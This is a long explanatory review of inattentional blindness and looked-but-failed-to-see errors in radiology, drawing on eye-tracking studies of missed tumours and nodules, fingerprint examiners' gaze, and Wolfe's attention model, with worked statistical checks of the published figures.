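The true miss rates may be slightly higher. Two of the 17 radiologists who said yes when asked about the breast cancer had just said that they noticed no other medically relevant findings. They may have said yes only because the question suggested it, and counting them as misses would raise the miss rate to 70%. The same adjustment raises the rate for the lymph nodes from 30% to 36%.

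Williams and colleagues suggest that radiologists missed the mass more often than the lymph nodes because the mass lay outside the chest wall, while the nodes lay inside it, nearer the lungs. Their statistical test assumed that separate groups had judged the two abnormalities, but the same 50 people judged both. A paired test is more suitable, and it gives p ≈ .01 even with the least favourable pairing of the published totals. The difference is real for this scan, but location is only one possible explanation, because the two abnormalities also looked different.

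Hults and colleagues object that the scan contained two unexpected findings, so noticing one may have prompted radiologists to look for another. This is a reasonable worry because swollen lymph nodes can be a sign of nearby cancer. Yet 35 radiologists reported the nodes and only 17 reported the mass, so at least 18 reported the nodes without the mass. If noticing the nodes did lead some radiologists to find the mass, even more would have missed it had it been the only unexpected finding.

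### The second study

To check that the abnormalities were visible, Williams and colleagues showed the same scan and a normal scan to 30 other radiologists. The radiologists marked their findings for each scan on a checklist of lung nodules, a breast mass, swollen lymph nodes, pneumonia, pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung's arteries) and no major findings. Only one of the 30 (3%) missed the breast mass, and three (10%) missed the lymph nodes.

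The mass was evidently easy to see for people who had a reason to look for it. The evidence on the lymph nodes is weaker, because the difference between 30% and 10% falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .053).

The two studies differed in more than the breadth of the search, so breadth alone can't be credited with the drop in misses from 66% to 3%. The biggest difference was that the list named a breast mass, so anyone who read it knew to check the breasts. Hults and colleagues left the second study out of their review for this reason. A radiologist at work usually has no such list, only a general duty to report what matters. Williams and colleagues did not test radiologists who were told only to report what matters, and the miss rate in that case could have fallen anywhere between the two results.

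The second task was also easier, because finding a single nodule was enough to tick "lung nodules", whereas the first group had to find and click on as many as they could. In Simons and Chabris's experiment, more viewers missed the unexpected event when the counting task was harder. The first group had also spent several scans marking only nodules, while the second group had seen at most one other scan beforehand. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that repeating the same task may have contributed to the misses.

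The second group took part online, on their own computers, and two thirds were fully qualified, compared with about half of the first group. These differences probably matter less, because an ordinary home screen is unlikely to make a tumour easier to see, and qualified radiologists in the first study did no better than trainees.

A list might also encourage people to tick things that aren't there. Fourteen of the 30 radiologists ticked pneumonia, which Williams and colleagues do not mention among the abnormalities in the scan. But nobody ticked a breast mass or swollen lymph nodes for the normal scan. Since there were no false alarms in 30 readings, the false alarm rate for the mass is probably below about 10%, far too low to explain why 29 of 30 reported it when it was there.

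The first study's main weakness is that it relied on one tumour in one patient. The interval from 52% to 78% accounts for chance in which radiologists took part, but not for the choice of scan. The radiologists also viewed the scan only on the lung setting. At work they could have switched to a soft-tissue setting, which would probably have given them another chance to notice the mass.

### How long the radiologists looked at the mass

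Radiologists who missed the mass looked at it for an average of 520 milliseconds, compared with 2,320 for those who reported it. The difference was statistically significant (p = .03). Williams and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor of about two, meaning that the hypothesis that the groups differed predicted the data about twice as well as the hypothesis that they didn't. This was below the minimum of three they had set for moderate evidence.

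The average of 520 milliseconds is not comparable to the 547 milliseconds for radiologists who looked at the gorilla and missed it, because the 520 seems to cover all 33 people who missed the mass, including any who never looked at it. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 1,359 milliseconds, more than twice the average. Viewing times can't be negative, so a few people must have looked for much longer than average and many for much less.

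The published figures set limits on how uneven this was. In seconds, the 33 looking times add up to 33 × 0.52 ≈ 17.2, and the standard deviation implies that their squares add up to about 68.0. It follows that

longest look ≥ 68.0 / 17.2 ≈ 4.0 seconds

number who looked ≥ 17.2² / 68.0 ≈ 4.3

So at least one radiologist looked at a 9 cm tumour for about four seconds and did not report it. At least five of the 33 looked at it, but we can't tell from the averages how many of the other 28 did. The experiment is strong evidence that radiologists can fail to report a large tumour while attending to something else, but weak evidence of how many do so while looking straight at it.

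The radiologists who reported the mass looked longer on average, but this does not show that looking longer helped them notice it, since people who spot a tumour naturally keep looking at it. Testing whether it helped would require knowing how long each radiologist had looked before noticing the mass.

### Liver donors and kidney donors

In the breast cancer study, radiologists were asked to mark nodules. At work, they more often learn what to look for from the patient's history. Williams and several of the same colleagues tested the effect of that history in a later study of 37 radiologists, which Hults and colleagues also review. The radiologists read abdominal CTs and reported any region that concerned them. The researchers told 18 of them that the patients hoped to donate part of their liver, and the other 19 that the patients hoped to donate a kidney. Both groups saw four normal scans,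 two scans with liver abnormalities and two scans with kidney abnormalities.

Eye tracking showed that the radiologists searched the organ mentioned in the story more thoroughly than the other one. They missed abnormalities in the other organ about 6% more often, but the difference was not statistically significant and the Bayes factor was inconclusive.

This is weak evidence that the story did not affect what they found. Each radiologist had two abnormalities to find in each organ, so the group had 74 chances per organ. If we treat these as independent and take the 6% as percentage points, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 points in favour of the other organ to 22 points in favour of the organ in the story. A moderate harmful effect would fit the data as well as no effect.

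The radiologists found only 44% of the abnormalities on average, so many may have been hard to see even for someone looking in the right place. They were also told to examine the whole scan, while the radiologists in the breast cancer study only had to mark nodules. Hults and colleagues add that the study did not report how many people noticed the first abnormality they came across, so the total is weak evidence about inattentional blindness.

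Radiologists should be given the patient's history even though it can narrow their search. Megan Mills, a radiologist who worked on both studies, told the University of Utah that reading a scan without such information is like looking for a needle in a haystack, and that a specific reason for the scan makes the search more manageable. Williams and colleagues cite a review that found that a patient's history improves sensitivity for relevant abnormalities. The drawback is that radiologists are more likely to miss findings unrelated to the history.

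Courts judge a radiologist against the standard of care, meaning what a competent colleague would have done. Williams and colleagues also argue that if most radiologists miss a large tumour while looking for something else, this standard should take account of the reason for the scan and the instructions that came with it. Their experiment supports taking the instructions into account, but participants only had to mark nodules, and a radiologist who signs a full report has a broader duty.

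### Does experience help?

Williams and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Daniel Memmert in which people with basketball experience were more likely than others to notice an unexpected event while watching a ball game. The gorilla study's comparison of radiologists with untrained people gave weak evidence of a similar advantage. Both results could arise because experience sharpens perception in general within a person's field, or because it makes the main task easier and leaves more attention to spare. Comparing people who all know the task helps to separate these explanations, because none of them is struggling with something entirely new.

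The radiologists in the breast cancer study ranged from six months to 42 years out of medical school. The table compares those who reported the mass with those who missed it. The last column shows how many times better the data fit "no difference" than "some difference". Williams and colleagues counted values above 3 as moderate evidence for no difference.

| | Reported the mass (17) | Missed the mass (33) | Bayes factor for no difference |
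|---|---|---|---|
| Years since medical school | 12.8 | 12.1 | 3.35 |
| Chest CTs read per week | 55 | 33 | 1.45 |
| Share of nodules found | 60% | 58% | 3.22 |
| Time spent on the scan | 145 s | 122 s | 1.47 |
| Share of the image searched | 49% | 44% | 2.04 |

Years of experience made no visible difference to whether radiologists reported the mass, and the results were similar for the lymph nodes. Chest specialists were no more likely than other radiologists to report the mass. Williams and colleagues conclude that expertise does not protect radiologists from inattentional blindness, but this claim is stronger than the figures support. With a Bayes factor of 3.35, someone who started at even odds would be only about 77% confident that years of experience make no difference.

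The number of scans a radiologist reads may matter more than years of experience. Radiologists who reported the mass read an average of 55 chest CTs a week, compared with 33 for those who missed it. For the lymph nodes, the averages were 47 and 24. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the Bayes factors were too close to 1 to be evidence against an effect.

The results on how the radiologists searched are just as uncertain. Those who reported the lymph nodes spent longer on the scan than those who missed them, an average of 140 seconds compared with 106 (p = .049). (These averages come from the paper's table; its text mistakenly reverses the two groups.) Williams told Orenstein that her team saw no relationship between how thoroughly radiologists searched and what they missed, but the study was too small to rule one out.

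In studies from other fields, experienced people sometimes noticed more than novices and sometimes less. Hults and colleagues describe a simulated traffic stop in which 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. In another study, anaesthetists and medical students watched a video of a simulated operation and reported any abnormalities. When the patient's head moved, 38 of 46 students reported it, compared with 13 of 31 anaesthetists. The anaesthetists may have missed the movement because they were concentrating on heart and breathing problems, or they may have seen it and thought it unimportant.

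Eliot Siegel, a radiologist at the University of Maryland, sees the same advantage in his trainees. He told Orenstein that they point out things he had not noticed or worried about, because they are less sure of what matters. If experience makes the task easier but also narrows what people attend to, the two effects could partly cancel out, and a study that compares readers only by years of experience would find little difference.

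### Whether some people are better at noticing

The meta-analysis by Simons and colleagues, which found little link between attention tests and noticing, also found that fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems) did not strongly predict noticing.

Misses are more predictable when people know the target may be present. Hults and colleagues cite studies in which vigilance measures predicted how often people missed a second target after finding a first, and conscientiousness predicted how many targets airport baggage screeners missed. An employer could therefore reasonably select screeners for conscientiousness to reduce missed weapons.

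According to Williams and colleagues, some researchers have concluded that noticing an unexpected object is largely a matter of chance and not a stable trait. The meta-analysis is consistent with this, but the correlation with other tests would look small even if some people were moderately better at noticing, because each person gives only one yes or no result.

Hults and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile these findings. Experience may change what people expect and where they search, without making them better at noticing what they don't expect. An experienced officer has learned to look for guns, so a gun on the dashboard surprises him less than it would a trainee. On this view, training could help radiologists notice particular incidental findings by teaching them to check for them, but would do little to help them notice findings it didn't cover.

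This idea is hard to test if expectations are inferred afterwards, because one can say that experts had learned to expect any object they noticed and had not expected any they missed. A fair test would measure expectations beforehand, for example by recording how often each radiologist had seen breast masses on chest CTs. The closest the breast cancer study comes is its comparison with chest specialists, who presumably see such masses more often than their colleagues. They did no better, which counts slightly against the idea, unless the instruction to mark nodules overrode what they had learned.

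## What recordings of gaze show about missed abnormalities

Eye tracking can show whether a radiologist looked at a tumour she left out of her report, which clinical records rarely do. Researchers have used it on radiologists since the 1960s. Nearly all of this work concerns lung nodules and breast lesions that the radiologists knew to look for, so their misses don't count as inattentional blindness, though many are looked-but-failed-to-see errors.

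### Matching the gaze to a nodule

A modern eye tracker shines infrared light at the eye and films it. The light reflects off the cornea, and software calculates the direction of gaze from the position of that reflection relative to the centre of the pupil (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019, *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*). Even after careful calibration, the estimate is typically off by half a degree to a degree of visual angle, which on a screen 60 cm away is 0.5 to 1 cm, as wide as many nodules.

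Researchers therefore draw a circle around the point of gaze and count the nodule as fixated if it falls inside. Ideally the circle would match the functional visual field, but the size of that field is uncertain. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* cites one estimate that the most effective radius for finding nodules is 3.5°, and an experiment in which detection fell by half when the nodule was 5° from the point of gaze. Rubin, Tall and colleagues found in *Perception of Lesions in the Gaze Cone Periphery* that the size of the field in CT scans depended on the size of the nodule and how cluttered the lung was around it, so any fixed radius is a compromise.

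When a radiologist scrolls through a CT scan, the software must record which slice is on the screen at each moment, as well as where the radiologist is looking. She can keep her eyes on one spot while the slices change, so when she looks at the same place on the screen twice, she may be seeing tissue several centimetres apart.

### Three kinds of miss

In 1978, Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody recorded the gaze of four observers searching 60 chest films for lung nodules. They sorted the misses into search, recognition and decision errors, categories that researchers still use. According to Brunyé and colleagues, a miss was a search error if the gaze never came within 2.8° of the nodule. If it did, the miss was a recognition error when the gaze stayed there for less than 600 milliseconds and a decision error when it stayed longer. About 30% of the misses were search errors,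 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors.

The names are interpretations, since the equipment measured only distance and time. Kundel and his colleagues took a short look to mean that the observer had failed to pick the nodule out from its background, and a long look to mean that the observer had picked it out and then wrongly dismissed it.

Suppose a radiologist misses three nodules. His gaze pauses for 300 milliseconds at 3.2° from nodule A and never gets closer. It pauses on nodule B twice, for 200 and 250 milliseconds, and on nodule C three times, for 300, 250 and 250 milliseconds. The table classifies these hypothetical misses under the 1978 rule and under a rule with a wider radius and a longer cutoff.

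| Nodule | Closest gaze | Total dwell time | 2.8° and 600 ms | 3.5° and 1,000 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2° | 300 ms | Search error | Recognition error |
| B | on the nodule | 450 ms | Recognition error | Recognition error |
| C | on the nodule | 800 ms | Decision error | Recognition error |

Under the second rule, all three become recognition errors, though the radiologist did nothing differently. The rule's radius is the 3.5° estimate above, and Donovan and Litchfield (2013) used the 1,000-millisecond cutoff in *Looking for cancer*.

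The circle also lets in looks that may have nothing to do with the nodule. For someone sitting 60 cm from a film, 2.8° is about 3 cm, so the circle is 6 cm across and covers 28.3 square centimetres. A chest film measures 35 by 43 cm, or 1,505 square centimetres. In a later experiment with images of that size, radiologists made an average of about 37 eye movements in a search of up to ten seconds. If 37 pauses fell at random on the film, the chance that at least one would come within 3 cm of a given nodule would be

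1 − (1 − 28.3 / 1,505)³⁷ ≈ 0.50

Radiologists don't look at random, and their gaze would have to land near an abnormality by chance several times to add up to 600 milliseconds. But in some of the misses counted as recognition errors, their gaze probably only passed near the abnormality.

### How quickly people can see a nodule

Carmody, Nodine and Kundel (1981), in *Finding lung nodules with and without comparative visual scanning*, measured how long a direct look has to last to detect a nodule. They made chest films with an artificial nodule 1.3 cm across. A cross showed three experienced observers where to look, and then the chest image appeared for between 60 and 480 milliseconds before a patterned image replaced it. The observers judged whether the cross had marked a nodule, which it had in half of the 6,912 presentations.

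The observers identified about 84% of the nodules in views of 180 milliseconds, and did no better with longer views, including those of 300 milliseconds. With slightly longer views they also judged about 95% of the healthy spots correctly, so they weren't simply reporting a nodule every time. A person who knows exactly where to look can therefore see most nodules of this kind in a single ordinary fixation. Someone searching a whole film also has to decide where to look next, which may be why researchers set their cutoffs so much higher. Still, a recognition error doesn't necessarily mean that the look was too short to see the nodule.

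Identification rates for individual nodules varied widely around the average. At 480 milliseconds, the observers identified all of the most visible nodules but only 53% of the least visible, even though the cross had directed their eyes and attention to the right place. Carmody and colleagues concluded that the information needed to judge a doubtful spot lies elsewhere on the film. A radiologist has to compare the spot with normal structures that can look like a nodule, such as a blood vessel or the end of a rib.

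Carmody and colleagues then looked for signs of such comparisons in the gaze of four other radiologists, who searched freely. They counted a comparison when the gaze landed on the nodule, jumped at least 5° away and came back. This happened for 19% of the nodules the radiologists reported with high confidence, 83% of those they reported with low confidence and 86% of those they looked at but did not report. Carmody and colleagues took the 86% figure to mean that the radiologists had noticed a possible abnormality and decided against reporting it.

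A trial ended as soon as the radiologist reported a nodule but otherwise ran for ten seconds, so missed nodules had more time to attract a second look. But the extra time probably doesn't explain the whole result. On films without a nodule, radiologists made only 59 such return trips in 94 trials, spread over the entire film. When radiologists looked back at a nodule they missed, they were most likely considering a suspicion that they then rejected. If so, many decision errors involve noticing the abnormality and misjudging it, unlike what seems to have happened with the gorilla.

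### Long looks at missed nodules

Manning, Ethell and Donovan (2004), in *Detection or decision errors?*, found even more long looks. Seven experienced radiologists searched 120 digital chest X-rays containing 81 nodules and missed 27% of them. The researchers told them not to report incidental findings. The researchers also tracked the eye movements of four radiologists on 45 of the images, which contained 33 nodules.

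These four had looked at every nodule they missed. They spent an average of 3.1 seconds on each, more than three times the 0.9 seconds that Manning and colleagues took as the minimum for detection. (They spent about twice as long on nodules they found.) In 65% of the misses the look lasted more than a second. Since the other 35% lasted a second at most, the long looks must have averaged at least

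(3.1 − 0.35 × 1) / 0.65 ≈ 4.2 seconds

The 2004 experiment found no search errors, compared with 30% in 1978. But among missed nodules that people did look at, the share that got long looks was almost the same, at 64% in 1978 and 65% in 2004. The match is partly luck, because the experiments used different cutoffs for a long look and each figure comes from only four people. Still, it suggests that the results differ mainly in how much of the image people looked at. The radiologists in 2004 had up to 40 minutes for each set of 40 X-rays, and a minute per X-ray may be long enough to look almost everywhere.

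Manning and colleagues found that the nodules radiologists missed were no less conspicuous than the ones they detected. They calculated an index of how conspicuous each nodule was from its size, contrast and sharpness of edge, and it explained only about half a percent of the variation in the radiologists' scores. They acknowledge that the index used only four lines of pixels through each nodule, which may have made it a poor measure, and that the nodules in the set didn't differ much in size or contrast. Their explanation is that nodules and normal structures can look so alike that even a conspicuous nodule is hard to classify.

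Radiologists decided much faster about healthy areas. About 80% of their correct "no nodule" decisions took less than a second, and Manning and colleagues suggest warning radiologists that a "no" reached after long thought is wrong more often than a quick one. That follows from the figures, but a long look is still weak evidence of a miss. Suppose that one in 20 of the spots a radiologist dismisses is really a nodule. Looks of more than a second occur for 65% of missed nodules and 20% of healthy spots, so after a long look the probability of a nodule rises from 5% to

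(0.05 × 0.65) / (0.05 × 0.65 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 15%

About 85% of the spots that the radiologist considered for a long time and dismissed would still be healthy.

A similar pattern appears in mammography. Nodine, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2002), in *Time course of perception and decision making during mammographic interpretation*, tracked three specialists and six trainees as they read 40 cases, half of them with lesions. The specialists detected 71% of the lesions within 25 seconds, and the trainees detected 46% within 40 seconds. With further searching, they found few new lesions and made more errors. People find the easy lesions first, so later decisions are harder, and errors would accumulate even if the extra time did no harm. The study therefore doesn't show that radiologists should stop sooner.

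In the same experiment, looks of a second were associated with detecting true lesions for the specialists but not for the trainees. Donovan and Litchfield also found that a given dwell time means different things in different people. They compared ten experts, ten first-year and ten third-year radiography students, and ten people with no experience of medical images. The four groups were about equally likely to look at a nodule, but once they had looked, the untrained people were less likely to report it than the third-year students or the experts. The experts also spent less time on nodules than either group of students, presumably because they needed less. If so, a look too brief for a student may be long enough for an expert, so the same cutoff can't be used for both.

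### Why CT scans give different results

Two years before their gorilla experiment, Drew, Vo and colleagues (2011) reported very different shares for CT in *Searching in Three Dimensions*. They gave five radiologists three minutes to search each of 12 shortened chest CTs, which contained an average of ten artificial nodules each.

| Share of missed nodules | Never looked at | Looked at briefly | Looked at for long |
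|---|---|---|---|
| Chest films, 1978 | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Digital chest X-rays, Manning and colleagues | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| Chest CT, Drew and colleagues | 46% | 44% | 9% |

The 1978 share of search errors is consistent with the 24 to 36% that *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* (2025) cites for mammograms. On CT, search errors are more common and there are almost no decision errors.

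In *Characterizing search, recognition, and decision in the detection of lung nodules*, Rubin and colleagues (2014) tracked the gaze of 13 radiologists reading 40 CT scans that contained 157 artificial nodules, each 5 mm across. They counted a part of the lung as searched if the gaze came within 50 pixels, or about 3 cm, of it. The radiologists searched an average of 26.7% of the lung in three minutes and 16 seconds, and each found between 47 and 114 of the nodules.

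The published ranges make it possible to work out the share of search errors for two of the radiologists. One brought 100 nodules within the radius and found 47 of them. That leaves 53 misses inside the radius and 57 outside it, so about 52% were search errors. Another brought 124 within the radius and found 103, leaving 21 misses inside and 33 outside, or 61% search errors. (The figures could shift slightly, because two of the 992 correct detections in the experiment were of nodules outside the radius.)

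Although only 26.7% of the lung counted as searched, the radiologists probably picked up something from the rest. Rubin and colleagues had placed the nodules at random, so a gaze unaffected by them should have come near roughly a quarter of them. Instead, between 55% and 91% of the nodules fell within the radius of the gaze, depending on the radiologist. This may be partly because a nodule spans several slices and needs to be near the gaze on only one of them, but the nodules probably also attracted the radiologists' gaze from outside the radius.

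This also affects how to read the researchers' claim, quoted in the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, that a nodule has a less than 1% chance of detection if the gaze never comes within 50 pixels of it. The figure is right for their data, but anyone who notices a nodule out of the corner of the eye will normally look at it before reporting it. The result therefore can't show how far from the point of gaze a radiologist can notice something.

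There are good reasons to expect the shares to differ between film and CT. An X-ray flattens the whole chest into one picture, so ribs and blood vessels overlap with nodules and create ambiguous shapes. CT separates these layers, so readers have fewer ambiguous shapes to misjudge, but they also have far more images to cover, often under time pressure. Drew and colleagues add that their artificial nodules may have been unusually easy to identify, which would also reduce decision errors.

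Radiologists who pause on a slice while scrolling may overestimate how much of it they have searched. People are bad at remembering where they have looked. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* describes an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought their eyes had paused. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked.

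Some of the difference may come from the measurement. In the gorilla experiment, three minutes spread evenly over the last scan allowed 0.75 seconds per slice. A nodule spanning three slices would then be on the screen for little more than two seconds in one pass, while the radiologist has a whole lung to look at. Many looks at nodules on CT may be short because the radiologist scrolled past the nodule, so brief looks at nodules on CT and on film are not really equivalent.

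Radiologists' errors also vary with how they scroll through the slices. "Drillers" keep their eyes on one region while moving rapidly up and down through the stack, whereas "scanners" move through it slowly and look widely over each slice. According to Williams and Drew, drillers tended to make more recognition errors and scanners more search errors. Drillers also performed better overall, but they read more CTs per week, so their scrolling may not be the reason. In breast tomosynthesis, which also produces a stack of slices, radiologists seemed to do some of both.

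The proportions of search, recognition and decision errors vary with the task, even on plain X-rays. In one set of chest X-rays, when people missed a further abnormality after finding one, 35% of the misses were recognition errors, 58% were decision errors and very few were search errors. In some kinds of abdominal examination, most such misses were search errors. None of these results fits well with the often repeated summary that the three types are about equally common.

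### Fingerprint examiners

Fingerprint examiners also overlook what they are looking for, but they work by comparing two images. They look for small details, such as the points where ridges end or split, that appear in both a print of unknown origin and one from a known finger. In *Characterizing missed identifications and errors in latent fingerprint comparisons using eye-tracking data*, Busey, Heise and colleagues (2021) tracked the eyes of 121 working examiners during 1,444 difficult comparisons. When both prints came from the same finger, the researchers counted "inconclusive" or "different fingers" as a missed identification. This standard is strict because they chose hard pairs on purpose, and most examiners identified only five of the 25 matching pairs.

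Some misses followed a cursory comparison. In 39 comparisons of matching prints, the examiner spent less than 20 seconds or made less than 15% of fixations in the slow, back-and-forth pattern typical of detailed comparison. All 39 ended in a missed identification. They made up 5.7% of the comparisons of matching prints and 9% of the missed identifications.

Other examiners had apparently compared the wrong places. Busey and colleagues used the sequence of eye movements to estimate which part of one print an examiner was trying to match with which part of the other. In 151 comparisons the average error was more than five ridge widths, and 126 of these (83%) were missed identifications. The percentages for cursory comparisons imply that about 63% (5.7 / 9.0) of all comparisons of matching prints ended in a miss, so the 83% is less striking than it sounds.

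Comparisons in the wrong places account for 29% of the missed identifications, and adding the cursory ones brings the total to at most 38%. In many of the rest, the examiners' gaze looked much like that of examiners who made the identification. Busey and colleagues infer that these examiners looked at the right places but took a distortion for a real difference, or wanted more evidence before committing themselves. Wanting more evidence would be a conservative criterion, which gaze recordings can't confirm. They admit that the inference is indirect, and the eye tracker was too imprecise to show which individual ridge details an examiner was using.

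In both the examiners' misses and the long looks at missed nodules, the viewer looked in the right place and something went wrong afterwards.

### Doubts about the cutoff

How long a radiologist looks at something doesn't prove whether they are paying attention to it. Their eyes can rest on a nodule while they are examining a nearby vessel or thinking about the last slice. Gaze alone also can't distinguish inattentional blindness from an ordinary miss, because the radiologists who looked at the gorilla without noticing it looked for about as long as people look at many expected targets that they miss.

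*From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* points out that a single cutoff for viewing time may put misses in the wrong category, because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two kinds of perceptual miss, according to whether the radiologist examined the affected area, and treats faulty reasoning as a separate problem. This avoids the contested cutoff between short and long looks, but it provides no way to tell whether perception or reasoning failed when someone looked at a nodule and missed it.

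*Microsaccade Dynamics Enhance Nodule Detection and Discriminate Reader Expertise Levels* (Alexander, Waite and colleagues, 2026) challenges the reliance on viewing time more directly. It examines microsaccades, tiny and mostly involuntary eye movements of less than 1° that occur while the gaze rests on a spot. Six qualified radiologists, 11 trainees and nine untrained people searched 148 chest X-rays. They knew each X-ray contained exactly one nodule, and they had to guess if they couldn't find it, so nobody could miss a nodule by being reluctant to report one.

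When people found the nodule, they made more microsaccades per fixation while looking at it than while looking elsewhere. When they missed it, there was no such difference. Alexander and colleagues argue that finding a nodule takes more than looking at it for long enough, and that microsaccades help the eye take in the detail. On this view, the traditional division of misses into recognition and decision errors leaves out part of what determines whether someone looking at a nodule finds it.

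People could be making more microsaccades because they have already spotted something suspicious. Alexander and colleagues got similar results when they excluded the last fixation before the response, but a person may well become suspicious earlier than that. They also compared fixations of equal length on the nodule and elsewhere, to check that longer fixations on the nodule didn't explain the result. They could do this only for trials on which people found the nodule, because on the others people seldom looked at it. To show that microsaccades differ between found and missed nodules, they would need enough failed trials to compare the two after equally long looks.

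## Theories of why a visible object goes unreported

Gaze recordings show that radiologists can look directly at a tumour or a gorilla without reporting it, but they do not show why. In *Normal blindness*, Wolfe and colleagues offer the broadest explanation, arguing that all looked-but-failed-to-see errors, from missed gorillas to missed typos, come from the same process. On their account, this process usually works well but inevitably produces some misses, even when people do nothing wrong.

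### From a fixation to an identification

The process begins again with each fixation, when attention selects a few of the items in the functional visual field. In the search for a T among Ls, at 20 letters a second, that means four or five of the 17 letters. The chance that attention selects a given letter is therefore between 4 in 17 and 5 in 17, or 24 to 29%. It grows with further fixations in the same area. If each fixation takes in k of the 17 letters, chosen afresh at random, the chance of selecting a given letter at least once in n fixations is

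1 − (1 − k / 17)ⁿ

| Fixations | Four letters per fixation | Five letters per fixation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2 | 42% | 50% |
| 4 | 66% | 75% |
| 8 | 88% | 94% |
| 12 | 96% | 98% |

The formula assumes that fixations are independent, so what a person selects in one doesn't affect what they select in the next. A person who never selected the same letter twice would get through all 17 in four or five fixations, but would do worse than the table suggests if their attention kept returning to the same few letters. In *Errors in visual search*, Li, Hulleman and Wolfe tested independence between whole searches of the same display and found that it held for clear letters but not for faint ones.

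Once attention has selected an item, the visual system still has to identify it. Wolfe and colleagues treat identification as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence, with a separate total for each thing the item might be. A bread roll produces a lot of evidence for "bread roll", a little for "rock" and almost none for "rabbit". The person recognises the item when one total reaches its threshold. Some totals take longer to do so. For example, people can tell that something is a car before they can tell that it is a luxury.

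People can process 20 items a second, even though each takes longer than a twentieth of a second, because they process several at once. If each took 200 milliseconds, four would be in progress at any moment (20 × 0.2). Since only a few fit at once, people must have some way to drop items that aren't leading to a decision. Wolfe and colleagues borrow a solution from a model by Hawkins and Heathcote, in which a timer runs while evidence accumulates. If the timer runs out before any evidence total reaches its threshold, the person drops the item and moves on.

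An example with invented numbers shows why this timer's setting matters. Suppose people take an average of 200 milliseconds to identify one kind of target and 300 to identify another, each with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. A timer set to 350 milliseconds would discard almost none of the fast targets and 16% of the slow ones. Shortening it to 300 would discard 2% of the fast targets and 50% of the slow ones. If people set the timer by how well they are doing on the fast targets, they will hardly notice that they are losing many more of the slow ones.

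A second timer, for the whole search, determines when a person who has found nothing gives up and says that no target is present.

### Applying the account to the gorilla

In Wolfe and colleagues' account, an observer can miss a visible object in four ways. Attention may by chance not select the object, or the object's features may guide attention away from it. If attention does select the object, the observer may discard it because the timer runs out too soon, or the object may be so unlikely that identifying it takes more evidence than the observer gathers.

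Some of the radiologists may have missed the gorilla because they happened not to select it for attention. The 12 who looked at it without reporting it fixated on it about twice on average. If it had been one of 17 items competing equally for attention, two fixations would have given it a 42 to 50% chance of selection. Its actual chance should have been higher, because people probably favour items close to the point of gaze. But at least 75% of the radiologists who looked at it missed it, which suggests that something besides chance contributed to the misses.

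One possible explanation is guidance, the use of features such as colour and shape to decide where attention goes next. Wolfe and colleagues imagine a radiologist looking near the dark gorilla while four or five small white spots, all plausible nodules, are also in view and take up the whole fixation. Guidance could also explain why eight radiologists never looked at the gorilla, and why Simons and Chabris's viewers noticed the black gorilla less often when following the team in white.

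If attention did select the gorilla, radiologists may have discarded it because the timer ran out before they recognized it. After four scans of deciding whether small spots were nodules, their timer may have adjusted to suit nodules, and a gorilla could take longer to recognize.

The threshold for "gorilla" would also have been high, because gorillas do not occur in lungs. High thresholds for unlikely things are usually helpful, since they stop people from seeing the Matterhorn in a letter A. Bayes' rule gives an idea of how much difference they could make. Suppose a radiologist thinks that a selected spot has a one in ten chance of being a nodule and a one in a million chance of being a gorilla. To reach even odds, the evidence must favour "nodule" by 9 to 1, or "gorilla" by about a million to 1. When evidence arrives at a steady rate, the time needed is proportional to the logarithm of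 these ratios, so the gorilla would take

ln(999,999) / ln(9) ≈ 6.3 times as long

The probabilities are made up, and evidence may build up at different rates for gorillas and nodules. A gorilla looks like nothing else in a lung, so each moment of looking should provide stronger evidence for it than for a faint nodule. Wolfe and colleagues give no rates or thresholds for gorillas, so their account explains how someone could look at one for half a second and miss it, but does not predict how long a look would be enough.

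Wolfe and colleagues offer a reason why the radiologists had no sense of having missed anything. Even without attention, the visual system produces a rough summary of the whole scene, and they suggest that people experience their best guess about what would produce that summary. When the scene is a slice of lung, that guess doesn't include a gorilla.

### Missing targets that people know about

The timer is the newest part of the account, and most of the support for it comes from experiments on hybrid search, in which people look for several kinds of target at once. Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill designed a version to imitate incidental findings in *How did I miss that?* (2017). Participants memorised three specific targets, such as a picture of a particular rabbit, and three categories, such as furniture. They then searched displays of photographed objects for any of the six. The specific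 pictures represent the suspected diagnosis, and the categories represent the less specific set of other findings a radiologist ought to report.

Twelve people took part in each experiment, and half the displays contained a target. The table shows how often they missed each kind.

| Make-up of the targets | Specific targets missed | Categorical targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| Half specific, half categorical (first experiment) | 9% | 27% |
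| Half specific, half categorical (second experiment) | 9% | 23% |
| 80% specific, 20% categorical | 5% | 37.5% |
| 20% specific, 80% categorical | 17% | 14% |

People missed categorical targets at more than seven times the rate of specific ones when the categorical targets were rare, but the difference disappeared when categorical targets were four times as common as specific ones.

These objects were not hard to recognise. In *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog*, Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe (2020) repeated the task and occasionally drew a red box around one object, so that people only had to say whether it was a target. People missed 2% of the categorical targets shown in a box and never mistook another boxed object for a target.

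In *Normal blindness*, Wolfe and colleagues attribute missed categorical targets, such as fruit, to the timer that limits how long people consider each item. People take longer to decide that a lemon is a fruit than to recognise a picture they have memorised. When most targets are memorised pictures, people learn to move on quickly, so they reject many lemons before recognising them as fruit. Wolfe and colleagues see no reason to think that attention selects categorical targets less often than memorised pictures.

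This is open to doubt, however, because a memorised picture has a known colour and shape to guide attention, while a category such as "furniture" does not. In the 2017 experiments, adding objects to the display generally slowed the search for categorical targets more than the search for specific ones. That could be because each object took longer to check, as the timer explanation requires, or because guidance was weaker, in which case attention may never have reached some of the missed targets.

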